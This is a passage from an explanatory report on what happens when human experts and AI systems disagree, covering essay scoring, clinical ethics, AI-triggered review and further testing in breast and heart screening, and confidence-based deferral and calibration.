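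PowerScore, a test-preparation company, put the permitted gap in 2015 at half a point on a scale from 0 to 6. It also said that fewer than 5% of cases needed a third or fourth human reader. A human score of 4 and a machine score of 5 would have been accepted under the GMAT rule but would have required a second reader under the GRE rule.

Averaging can leave part of an error in place. Suppose an essay deserves a 5, and the first reader gives it a 3 while e-rater and the second reader both give it a 5. The GRE rule produces a 4, even though two of the three scores were correct. A tie-breaker's score would replace the first reader's and produce a 5. But if the first reader was right and the second was wrong, averaging halves the second reader's mistake. Averaging is a reasonable compromise when the two readers are equally reliable and the score is a matter of degree, but it doesn't work for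 a yes/no diagnosis, which has no midpoint.

Using the program only as a check also limits the damage from a bad model. For *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014), ETS researchers deliberately biased the model to imitate training on a less able group of test takers. The need for extra human readings rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement between scores for the whole writing section also rose, perhaps because more essays received a second human score. The bias mainly took up more of readers' time. Agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right, though, because no test can confirm an essay's score the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis.

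The GRE later gave the program a share of the score. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* explains that ETS averages the human and machine scores when they "closely agree" and brings in a second person when they don't. Small machine errors can therefore affect the result without triggering a review. This is more of a concern with essays written by AI. ETS's *AI assisted writing implications for automated scoring* reports that e-rater scored such essays higher than human raters did, because it rewards fluent language even when the argument is thin. If the gap were too small to bring in a second person, the higher machine score would raise the final score.

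### Defer, overrule or ask another doctor

Essay readers answer the same question as the program, but doctors may also have to weigh a patient's wishes and explain their decision. Ethicists therefore disagree about what doctors should do when an AI contradicts them. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) distinguishes three positions: deferring to the AI, overruling it and seeking a second human opinion.

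The argument for deferring to the AI is that it is more likely to be right. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that a doctor who wants to believe what is most likely to be true should follow a superior AI, although they worry that this would undermine patient-centred care. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens consider a dermatologist and an AI that are equally confident in different diagnoses. They suggest that deferring would be reasonable because the AI has probably learned from several experts. But an AI can learn mistakes that those experts share, and it may lack information that the doctor has.

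Support for overruling comes mainly from laws and guidelines. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to disregard or reverse its output. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules rarely explain when a doctor should use this power. Having the power to overrule the AI also doesn't mean always using it, since always overruling the AI would make it pointless.

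The best-known argument for a second opinion is in Kempt and Nagel's *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2021). Under their "rule of disagreement", a doctor whose initial diagnosis differs from the AI's must consult another doctor. They argue that two doctors, unlike a doctor and an AI, can explain their reasons to each other and share responsibility for the decision as equals. This argument doesn't depend on the second doctor being more accurate than the AI, so it can justify a tie-breaker even where deferring to the AI would produce just as few errors.

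### Testing the case for a second opinion

Pozzi and colleagues test all three positions on an invented case. A 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small clot in the lung. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers close monitoring without drugs. Asking another doctor could delay urgent treatment, and that doctor might recommend a third option. Pozzi and colleagues also doubt that the second doctor would be free of the first one's biases.

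Doctors report similar problems with ordinary second opinions. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany*, specialists warned that conflicting opinions can delay treatment and leave patients unable to judge who is right. Delay is a serious concern in an emergency, but much less so in screening, where a second reading can usually wait a day. Hospitals can also decide in advance what to do for urgent patients while they wait.

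A second person can't give a third answer to a yes/no diagnosis, but third answers are common in treatment decisions. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a review, includes a study in which the second opinion matched the first diagnosis for 53% of patients but recommended the same operation for only 16%. Another study in the review found 96% agreement on diagnosis. In *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany*, specialists confirmed only a third of the original treatment recommendations. Patients who seek a second opinion often have doubts already, so these rates may exaggerate how often doctors differ in general. They still suggest that a second doctor often won't settle a dispute about treatment.

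Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard procedure suits every disagreement. The doctor and the AI may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently or prioritize different risks. The doctor in their example could repeat a test, ask the patient what matters most or choose a shorter course of treatment. Their conclusion is persuasive for treatment decisions, which may have no single right answer. For yes/no diagnoses, letting the doctor decide how to respond leaves many errors uncorrected, since people in the ten datasets accepted the AI's advice in only about a third of the disagreements where it was right.

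Kempt and Nagel require a doctor to justify a diagnosis further only when the AI contradicts it. In *Agree to disagree* (2022), Jongsma and Sand also object that agreement needs justification too, because the doctor and the AI may have reached the same answer for different reasons and may both be wrong. The 15% error rate among agreements in the ten datasets supports their objection, but it isn't a reason to avoid asking a second doctor about disagreements.

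The rule also gives doctors a reason to avoid disagreeing. In a summary of their paper, Kempt and Nagel accept that a doctor could change a diagnosis to match the AI's to avoid the extra review. They propose either technical safeguards, such as an AI that only reacts to the doctor's diagnosis, or an appeal to professional ethics. A technical safeguard is more reliable, and software that stores the doctor's first answer already provides one.

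The second doctor's independence also needs protection. The review *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, in which doctors giving second opinions admitted leaving out minor disagreements to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. As with adjudicators, it helps if the second doctor gives an answer before seeing the other two. The doctors can then discuss their reasons, which preserves the exchange that Kempt and Nagel value.

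*Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones* notes that, depending on the country, the original pathologist may remain liable after referring a case to a second pathologist. It recommends recording what the second pathologist was asked to review, what information they received and which of the two is responsible for each part of the diagnosis.

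## Senior review and further tests in medical screening

Screening services that send disagreements to a further doctor often send only the scans that the human readers have cleared and the AI has flagged. To judge whether this extra review is worthwhile, a hospital needs to know its yield, the share of reviewed scans that lead to a cancer diagnosis.

### A Hungarian programme with senior reviewers

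MaMMa Klinika, a breast-screening institution in Hungary, added such reviews at four sites between 2021 and 2023. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, which was much like GEMINI's and used the same software, Mia. If the ordinary double reading, done without AI, cleared a scan that Mia flagged, an additional arbitrator reviewed it and could see the areas Mia had marked. These arbitrators were senior readers who averaged about 25,000 screening scans a year, twice as many as their colleagues.

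The reviews became routine in July 2022, after two pilots. Over the next seven months, the senior readers reviewed 1,186 of 15,953 scans and recalled 48 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Ordinary double reading had already found 238 cancers, so the reviews raised the total by about 5%.

Senior readers found 11 cancers in the 1,186 scans that double reading had cleared but the AI had flagged, a yield of 0.93%. Double reading had also cleared 13,539 scans that the AI did not flag. Ng and colleagues knew of only four other cancers that the programme had missed, and if all four were among those 13,539 scans, the rate there was 0.03%. A flagged scan was then about 30 times as likely to contain a known cancer. If senior readers had reviewed 1,186 cleared scans chosen at random, they could have expected about one of them to contain a cancer.

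The true contrast is probably smaller, because the count of missed cancers is incomplete. Follow-up covered only two to nine months of the two-year screening interval, and nobody reread the unflagged scans. Ng and colleagues cite rates of 0.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 women for interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. Those rates would mean 11 to 78 cancers in a group of this size.

Even in hindsight, radiologists can find only about 22% of such cancers on the earlier scan. If there were 78 such cancers and the AI had flagged none of the visible ones, the unflagged scans would include about 17 visible cancers, a rate of 0.13%. The rate among flagged scans would still be seven times as high.

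Ng and colleagues don't say whether the four known misses were among the scans that senior readers reviewed. If some were, the senior readers saw those scans and missed the cancers. The study's total of known cancers drops from 253 to 251 in a simulation of a stricter AI cut-off for the same women, so the count seems to depend partly on which scans the AI flagged.

### What the last few hundred reviews found

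The same simulation shows the downside of the programme's chosen cut-off. Reviewers had already judged every scan that the stricter cut-off would flag, because the chosen one flags all of those too.

| | Cut-off in use | Stricter cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans reviewed | 1,186 | 457 | 729 |
| Women recalled | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Cancers found | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Reviews per cancer | 108 | 46 | 729 |

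Senior reviewers read an average of 108 scans per cancer found, but the yield fell steeply as the scans became less suspicious. Ten of the 11 cancers were in the 457 most suspicious scans, and the remaining 729 reviews found only one. In GEMINI's simulation, a stricter cut-off similarly missed one of its 11 cancers. A service deciding how many scans to review should therefore consider what the last few hundred reviews are likely to find. With only one cancer in those 729 scans, however, the true rate in that group is uncertain and could be as high as about 1 in 130.

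In the larger of the two pilots, three senior readers separately judged each of 1,024 flagged scans, and one of them made the final decision after considering all three opinions. They recalled 22 women, of whom 13 had cancer (59%). In live use, with one reviewer per scan, only 23% of the women the reviewers recalled had cancer. Pooling opinions may have filtered out false alarms, but the pilot also used a looser cut-off and covered a different period. It took about 236 readings to find each cancer, more than twice as many as in live use.

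None of this shows that the reviewers had to be senior. Nobody gave the same flagged scans to ordinary radiologists, or asked the senior readers to judge them without the AI's marks. A less experienced reader who saw the marked areas might have found as many of the 11 cancers. An independent repeat of the evaluation would also help, because several of the researchers, including Ng, worked for Mia's maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies.

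### A third reader in Germany

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) followed 15,356 women at the six sites of a German screening unit. A mammogram went to a consensus conference if either of two radiologists found it suspicious or if the software, Transpara, gave it a risk score of 10 on a scale from 1 to 10. The radiologists could see the software's result at the conference, but not when they first read the scan.

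Screening found 115 cancers, ten of which only the AI had flagged. Subtracting the published totals from one another shows what happened to each kind of flag:

| Flagged by | Scans discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 861 | 149 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Radiologists only (one or both) | 1,041 | 414 | 13 | 1.2% |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 362 | 275 | 92 | 25% |

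Scans that only the AI flagged increased the conference's workload by 61%. They were as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as scans that only radiologists flagged, yet the conference recalled 17% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 40% of those flagged only by radiologists. Scans that both the AI and a radiologist flagged were about 20 times as likely to lead to a diagnosis as scans that only the AI or only radiologists flagged.

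Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI flagged were invasive, and all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly and responds to hormone treatment. The 13 cancers that the AI missed included four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type with fewer treatment options. Finding a slow-growing tumour two years earlier may help a patient less than finding a fast-growing one, so counting cancers alone could overstate the benefit of the AI's flags. It also understates what a service would lose by ignoring scans that only a radiologist flags.

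One of the 13 missed cancers was on a scan that scored 10 because of a spot in the other breast. A trigger that compares only "recall" with "no recall" would treat that scan as an agreement, although the radiologist's and the AI's results were based on different findings. Comparing the marked locations would reveal such cases.

Lehnen and colleagues also found that a narrower trigger could have saved work. There were no cancers among scans that scored 10 only because of calcium deposits that themselves scored low. The researchers found this after the fact, so another service would have to confirm it before leaving such scans out.

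### Yield by who flagged the scan

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD was larger and recorded each reader's flags separately. Two radiologists and an AI, Lunit's Insight MMG, read scans from 54,991 women, and every scan that any of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, report how many women the discussion recalled and how many of those had cancer. Multiplying the two rates gives the yield per flagged scan:

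| Flagged by | Scans | Recalled | Cancer among recalled | Yield per flagged scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7% |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28% |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged by the AI, although the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. The panel recalled 360 women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, and found nine cancers. It recalled 244 women whom the AI and one radiologist had flagged, and found 61 cancers. The absence of an AI flag is therefore useful evidence of a false positive when two radiologists flag a woman, but relying on it would have meant not recalling nine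 women with cancer.

The higher rate of cancer among recalls from the AI's flags doesn't show that the AI was more accurate, because a panel that accepts only the most obvious 4.6% of flags will find cancer in a large share of the women it recalls. The number of cancers found per flagged scan avoids most of this problem, but it still leaves out cancers in women the panel didn't recall. If the panel had recalled women for AI-only flags at the same rate as for flags from a single radiologist, it would have recalled about 180 more. Even if only 3.4% of those women had cancer, the panel would have found about six more cancers.

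Dembrower and colleagues suspect that panels trust a colleague's flag more than the AI's. They also suggest that the signs the AI picks up may be less obvious to a radiologist (quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*). Recall rates would be the same under either explanation. Following up the women who were not recalled would show how many cancers the panel dismissed, but not why. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could show panels the same flags with the source hidden.

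### About one cancer in every hundred reviews

Four programmes have now reported a yield for scans that the human readers cleared but the AI flagged. They used software from three makers.

| Programme | Share of all scans reviewed | Reviews | Cancers | Yield | Extra cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI, Scotland | 12.4% | 1,345 | 11 | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| MaMMa Klinika, Hungary (live use) | 7.4% | 1,186 | 11 | 0.9% | 0.7 |
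| Third reader, Germany | 5.6% | 861 | 10 | 1.2% | 0.7 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | 3.4% | 1,886 | 19 | 1.0% | 0.3 |

The yields are close even though the share of scans reviewed varied widely, so the programmes that reviewed more scans found more extra cancers. Within the Hungarian programme, however, the yield fell sharply as the cut-off became looser, so the similar yields don't mean that a hospital can keep lowering its AI's cut-off and expect one cancer per hundred reviews. The programmes also differed in their patients, software and readiness to recall, and these differences may have cancelled out by chance.

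A yield of about 1% is a reasonable first guess for planning where two people have already cleared the scan. The yield could be much higher where only one person reads each scan, because the AI catches mistakes that a second radiologist would have caught.

### Panels that overrule correct alarms

All four yields depend on the reviewers' decisions, so they leave out any cancer that the reviewers saw and dismissed. Google and several NHS organisations used old scans with known outcomes to measure how often this happens. Their paper, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, covers 50,000 women at two English screening services. The researchers compared the original two human readers with a pair consisting of the original first reader and Google's AI. Twenty-two accredited readers then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it.

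*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), written by two Google managers, reports that the two screening services had different triggers for arbitration. One sent a case to arbitration when the human and AI readings disagreed. The other did so whenever either reading favoured recall, so its arbitrators also saw cases where the human and the AI agreed on recall. The arbitrators worked in pairs and saw the first reader's opinion, the AI's answer and the areas the AI had marked.

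After arbitration, replacing the second reader with the AI gave results no more than five percentage points worse than those of two human readers, both for finding cancers and for clearing healthy women. It would also have cut the number of human readings by an estimated 46%. But the arbitration panels overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged for recall. Most of these women's cancers had been found between screening rounds or at the next round.

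This probably removed much of the AI's advantage. In a companion study of 115,973 mammograms, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI detected 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human readers, but raised slightly more false alarms. It also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. A reviewer who rejects such flags because the scan looks normal discards the cases where the AI can find cancers that human readers miss.

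These detection rates are well below the 94% reported for double reading in Hungary. Part of the gap arises because they are for one reader rather than two, but the length of follow-up matters more. The NHS researchers tracked the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the scan, while the Hungarian figure counts only the few that had appeared within nine months. A programme with short follow-up will therefore seem to miss very few cancers, and nearly all of those misses will seem to fall among its human-AI disagreements.

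Accepting every AI alarm would mean accepting many false ones. The AI in the companion study raised false alarms for 5.7% of women without cancer. At that rate, it would raise about 2,600 among the 45,602 women in the arbitration study, where the panels removed many false alarms. It is also uncertain how many of the 93 women would have benefited, because a cancer found three years later may have been too small for any test to confirm when the AI flagged the scan.

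### Where only one radiologist reads the scan

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so an AI-triggered review can provide a second reading for a small share of patients. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) reports on ASSURE, a study of this approach at 109 sites in four states. It included 579,583 exams, 208,891 of them after the sites introduced the AI. The cancer detection rate rose 21.6%, from 4.59 per 1,000 exams before the AI to 5.58 per 1,000 with it.

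If the AI's score was above a fixed threshold and the radiologist had decided against recall, the software sent the exam to a breast-imaging specialist whom the practice had chosen for experience and past performance. This happened for 16,763 exams, or 8.0%. If the specialist also found the exam suspicious, the two doctors discussed it. The original radiologist made the final decision, so one who stuck to a wrong answer could still prevent a recall.

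The radiologists had already seen the AI's rating of the exam, on a four-level scale of suspicion, and its boxes around suspicious areas, so the review covered only the disagreements that remained. Louis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of the review.

The study doesn't report how many cancers the specialists found, so the review's yield can only be estimated roughly from the totals. At the earlier detection rate, the sites would have found about 959 cancers in the AI period, but they found 1,166. If the review accounted for all 207 extra cancers, its yield would be 1.2%. Statistical uncertainty in the increase alone gives a range of about 0.7% to 1.8%, and any cancers found because of the AI's first assessment would lower the estimate.

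Radiologists also made about 1,250 more recalls during the AI period than they would have at the earlier rate. There was roughly one extra cancer for every six extra recalls, compared with one cancer for every 23 recalls before the AI. This makes it unlikely that the radiologists found more cancers merely by recalling more women.

The study compared exams from September 2021 to May 2022 with exams from August to December 2022, rather than randomly assigning exams to the old or new method. Louis and colleagues still found an increase after adjusting for age, race, breast density and radiologist, but other changes between the periods could have contributed. DeepHealth makes the software and doesn't share the data. Seven of the nine authors were its employees or shareholders, and the other two were its consultants.

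Louis and colleagues also write that the system gives nearly the full benefit of double reading for less than a tenth of the added effort. They compare their 21.6% increase with an older estimate that double reading in the United States would find 11% more cancers. The comparison isn't fair because their figure also includes the effect of showing the AI's assessment to every first reader. A fairer test would give one group of radiologists the AI's assessment alone and another the assessment plus the review.

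### Asking the same radiologist to look again

A service can also send a disputed scan back to the radiologist who has just cleared it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the German study PRAIM did this with software called Vara MG. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the AI had classified as highly suspicious, the software showed an alert, which Eisemann and colleagues call a safety net, and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then accept or reject the alert.

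Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared for 2,233. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077, and 204 of these women had cancer. That is 9.1% of the alerts shown, about nine times the usual figure for scans that two people have cleared. Part of the difference comes from a strict cut-off, since the AI rated only 1.5% of scans as suspicious enough for an alert. Also, only one of the two radiologists had to clear a scan for the alert to appear, so in some of the 204 cases the other may have spotted the cancer without help.

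The trigger was a true disagreement, although radiologists had some indirect information about the AI's assessment. The software tagged more than half of all scans as normal before anyone read them, so radiologists could infer from a missing tag that the AI was less sure. Radiologists also chose when to use the software. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically and estimated that the AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher than the control group's, with no increase in recalls.

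A second look by the same radiologist is quick to arrange. The median reading time was 99 seconds for scans with an alert, compared with 30 seconds for scans that the AI had neither flagged nor tagged as normal. But radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues don't report how many of the women whose alerts were rejected later turned out to have cancer. A hospital could ask a senior reader to check a sample of the rejected alerts to see whether the first radiologist had dismissed them too easily.

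PRAIM also measured the opposite disagreement, in which radiologists sent scans to a consensus conference although the AI had tagged them as normal. These 8,032 scans led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, so cancer was found in 0.25% of the scans discussed. A service with little time for review could reasonably give such scans lower priority than those that set off an alert, but it would risk missing cancers like these 20.

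### When a new test is better than a new opinion

In most of these reviews, the reviewer either recalled the woman for further tests or sent her home based on the same images the first readers had seen. In Hungary, 1,138 of the 1,186 women got no further test. Reviewing the same images again can correct a mistake, but it adds no information if the image is ambiguous.

Senior review can find only the cancers that show on the image. Suppose that 1,000 disputed scans include 20 cancers. Twelve have left a faint sign on the image, and dense tissue hides the other eight completely, so their scans look the same as those of healthy women. A perfect reader would find 12, and so would a panel of ten perfect readers. A realistic senior reader who recognises three-quarters of the faint signs would find nine. An MRI scan, which uses a contrast agent and does not depend on breast density in the same way,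 would find 18 if it detected 90% of the cancers.

Suppose the best possible reading of an image leaves a 2% chance of cancer, or odds of about 1 to 49. More opinions on the same image can bring a careless reader's estimate closer to 2%, but only new information, such as another test, can justify moving a careful reader's estimate away from it. If an abnormal test result is eight times as likely in a woman with cancer as in a healthy one, it multiplies the odds by eight and raises the chance of cancer to 14%. A normal result lowers the chance below 2%.

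A further test has to show something that the original image does not. Repeating a mammogram could help if the woman had moved or the picture was blurred, but it would do little for a tumour hidden by dense tissue. An AI's flag can also be new information, since the software may use patterns in the image that people cannot see. A biopsy or a different kind of scan can check the flag even when another radiologist can't see the pattern behind it.

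Further tests have drawbacks that a senior review does not. In the example, 1,000 MRI scans would find nine more cancers than the senior reader would. If MRI gave a false alarm for 11% of healthy women, about 108 of them would also need further investigation. Asking the senior reader to look first would not avoid many of these scans, because the eight hidden cancers would look like healthy tissue to the reader. The hospital would need another way to choose whom to test.

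### MRI after a cleared mammogram

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI used an AI score to choose which women to invite for supplemental MRI. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. They scored mammograms from 59,354 women and selected the top 6.9%, excluding anyone radiologists had already recalled. They invited 3,821 women, and 1,315 agreed to take part. They randomly assigned 663 of these women to MRI, and 559 had the scan.

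MRI found cancer in 36 of the 559 women, or 6.4% (plausible range 4.7% to 8.8%). Most of the cancers were invasive, with a median size of 13 mm measured in the tissue removed at surgery. In an earlier Dutch trial that chose women for MRI because they had extremely dense breasts, the rate was 1.65%, about a quarter as high.

The trigger only partly reflected disagreement between the AI and the radiologist. The score averaged the results of three models, which assessed signs of cancer, the woman's risk of developing cancer within five years, and how well her breast tissue could hide a tumour. A woman could reach the top 6.9% because her mammogram was hard to read, even if the AI found no cancer on it. In 16 of the 36 women with cancer, the score for risk or hidden tumours was higher than the score for signs of cancer. For these women, the high score mainly meant that a clear mammogram was weak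 evidence that they did not have cancer, which does not contradict a radiologist who saw nothing on it.

The 6.4% from MRI cannot be fairly compared with the 1% from senior review because the women were chosen differently. The women in ScreenTrustMRI had volunteered, some perhaps because of cancer in the family. Most were also having their first breast MRI, which can find tumours that have built up over several years. To compare the two kinds of escalation directly, a trial would have to give senior review and MRI to the same women.

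Salim and colleagues planned part of this comparison. In hindsight, they noticed subtle signs in some of the 36 mammograms, and they intended to have radiologists reread all the mammograms in the trial. A second reading would be the cheaper option if it found most of the cancers, but the case for MRI would be much stronger if it did not.

The trial's cost estimate assumed that an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram, so the 16 MRI scans needed to find one cancer cost about as much as 155 mammograms. That compares favourably with ordinary Swedish screening, which finds about one cancer per 200 mammograms. The estimate leaves out the follow-up of unclear results. Radiologists found something that needed investigation in 95 of the 559 women, and 24 of those 95 had not had a biopsy by the time of the report, mostly because the spot did not show up again on ultrasound.

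Finding more cancers does not prove that the women live longer or need less treatment. The main purpose of ScreenTrustMRI was to compare advanced cancers over 27 months between women assigned to MRI and to no MRI, but the 2024 report covers only what the MRI scans found.

### Heart ultrasound after an AI-flagged ECG

Doctors can also use a cheap test to choose patients for a more informative one. EAGLE, a randomised trial at 45 American clinics and hospitals, used this approach to look for low ejection fraction, a weakness in which the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Ultrasound can measure ejection fraction directly, but the trial's AI looked for signs of the problem in routine electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021)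 reports results for 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure.

The trial assigned whole primary-care teams either to receive the AI's results or to work as usual. The AI flagged about 6% of patients in both groups, which makes them easy to compare:

| Patients whom the AI flagged | Usual care | AI result sent to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Had a heart ultrasound | 38.1% | 49.6% |
| New diagnosis within 90 days | 14.5% | 19.5% |

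For every 100 flagged patients, the alerts led to about 11.5 more ultrasounds and five more diagnoses. So for every five extra ultrasounds, doctors diagnosed more than two patients with weak hearts who would otherwise have been missed, at least for a while. Across all patients, the share who had an ultrasound rose only from 18.2% to 19.2%, which could be due to chance, so the AI mostly helped doctors decide who should have one.

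In the EAGLE trial, a positive AI result triggered an email to the doctor suggesting an ultrasound, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, a study of doctors in the trial. The doctors had not first recorded whether the patient seemed to have a weak heart, so the trigger was not a disagreement between doctor and AI. EAGLE therefore supports following up a positive AI result with a better test, but it can't show whether positive results that contradicted a doctor were more or less reliable than the rest.

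Even with reminders, half of the flagged patients did not have an ultrasound. Doctors could decline the suggestion if they gave a reason. Some refusals may have been sensible, but the trial doesn't show how many of the untested patients had a weak heart. With automatic referral, more of the flagged patients would have been tested, but more people with normal hearts would also have had ultrasounds.

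Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a later randomised trial with hospital inpatients, reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. According to the review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, the alerts led doctors to consult a cardiologist more often for high-risk patients. The hospital did not do more ultrasounds overall, but those it did were more likely to find a weak heart. The cardiologist could use the patient's history and symptoms as well as the ECG to decide who needed an ultrasound. The review adds that neither trial was designed to test whether earlier diagnosis kept patients out of hospital or helped them live longer.

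## Escalation by confidence score

A service can also choose cases for review without asking a person to judge each one first. The AI answers every case and estimates how likely its answer is to be right. If the estimate is above a threshold, the AI's answer stands. Otherwise, the case goes to a person. This can save far more human work than comparing a person's answer with the AI's on every case, but nobody reviews the errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

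### Where a confidence score comes from

An image-reading AI usually gives each possible answer a number, with the numbers scaled to add up to 1. The largest, the class probability of the chosen answer, can serve as the AI's confidence score. Language models calculate similar probabilities for each piece of text they write, but companies that sell access to a model often hide them. Users can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count matching answers. If 17 of 20 answers match, the confidence score is 85%.

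A stated percentage can be almost meaningless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small language models (three to nine billion parameters) give near-maximum confidence scores more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. The hidden probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones considerably better. Counting matching answers has a different weakness, since a model that makes the same mistake all 20 times will look certain.

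Xu and colleagues tried both methods that need no hidden probabilities. They asked GPT-5-mini each question 20 times, grouped free-text answers by meaning, and took the most common answer. The model's average stated confidence across the responses that gave this answer was slightly more useful than the share of responses that gave it.

### Calibration and ranking

An AI's raw confidence often needs correcting. If an AI is right on only 70% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, a hospital can read its 90% as 70%. Two common methods use cases with known answers to correct the whole scale. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. For GPT-5-mini, isotonic regression cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 18 percentage points to 8.

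Both methods normally keep cases in the same order, apart from ties. If a reviewer has time for the 100 least confident cases out of 1,000, recalibrating the scores will hardly change which cases the reviewer gets. The scores help find errors only if the AI gives its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. An AI that is right on 69% of questions and reports 69% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which cases to review.

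Researchers measure this ranking ability with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information and 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

The Brier score combines calibration and ranking. For each answer, it takes the stated probability *p*, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. Averaged over *n* answers:

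Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A judge that states 90% confidence scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge gets the lowest average score by stating its true belief.

### A low risk score is a confident negative

Screening software usually reports how suspicious a scan looks, which is different from how confident the software is. If a calibrated AI puts the chance of cancer at 0.1%, it is 99.9% confident that the woman does not have cancer. It is least confident when it puts the chance at 50%. For a yes/no question with a cut-off of 50%, confidence is the larger of the chance of cancer and the chance of no cancer.

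This formula works badly for rare diseases. Suppose six in 1,000 women screened have cancer and the AI gives one woman a 4% risk. Her risk is more than six times the average, but the AI is 96% confident that she is healthy, so a rule that accepted any answer above 95% confidence would send her home. Screening services therefore set thresholds on the risk itself and treat high and low risks differently.

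Many risk scores are not probabilities. In the German third-reader study, only about 8% of the scans with the top score of 10 led to a cancer diagnosis. A hospital has to learn what each score means from the outcomes of its own patients.

### Choosing a threshold

Whether to escalate a case depends on the reviewer as well as the AI. Let *c* be the AI's calibrated confidence, *h* the chance that the reviewer would get the case wrong, and *r* the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. If all errors are equally serious, escalation is worthwhile when:

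1 − *c* > *h* + *r*

If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time and a review costs 2% as much as an error, a hospital should escalate cases where the AI's confidence is below 88%. But cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. If reviewers are wrong on 40% of those cases, the threshold falls to 58%.

Hospitals rarely know these costs exactly. They can instead set the threshold so that escalated cases fill the review budget, or try many thresholds on past cases and keep the best. Xu and colleagues chose their threshold by testing steps of 0.01 on 634 questions, then measured accuracy on 952 others.

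### Learning when to defer

A single confidence threshold doesn't account for differences in how well people judge the cases below it. Suppose an AI is 60% confident about two X-rays. One has a faint fracture that radiologists recognise half the time, and the other has an unusual metal implant that they recognise 95% of the time. A threshold of 70% would send both to a radiologist, although the radiologist is likely to do better than the AI only on the second.

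Learned deferral is meant to avoid this by also estimating how likely the person is to be right. The developers need past cases with the AI's answer, a person's answer and a reference standard. They use these to train a model that predicts how likely the AI and the person each are to be right on a new case. The system defers if the person's chance is higher by enough to justify a review. It can defer even when the AI is 85% confident, if people are right on 98% of similar cases. Xu and colleagues cite *Predict responsibly* by David Madras and colleagues (2018) and a 2020 paper by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag as early work on this idea, and note that most tests of such methods have used narrow tasks and fairly weak AI systems.

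Once a deferral system is running, people answer only the cases it sends them. The hospital then stops learning how well they would have done on the others, and its estimates of their accuracy may become outdated as staff and patients change. Giving people a random sample of those other cases would keep the estimates current.

People can also state their own confidence. Xu and colleagues tested a rule that used the human answer only if the person's confidence was above one threshold and the AI's was below another, and a simpler rule that followed whichever was more confident. People's confidence also needed recalibrating, since it differed from their accuracy by an average of 16 points. People must judge the case before they can state their confidence, so these rules may improve accuracy but save little work. Learned deferral instead predicts the person's accuracy before they have seen the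 case.

### Mammograms sorted by an AI

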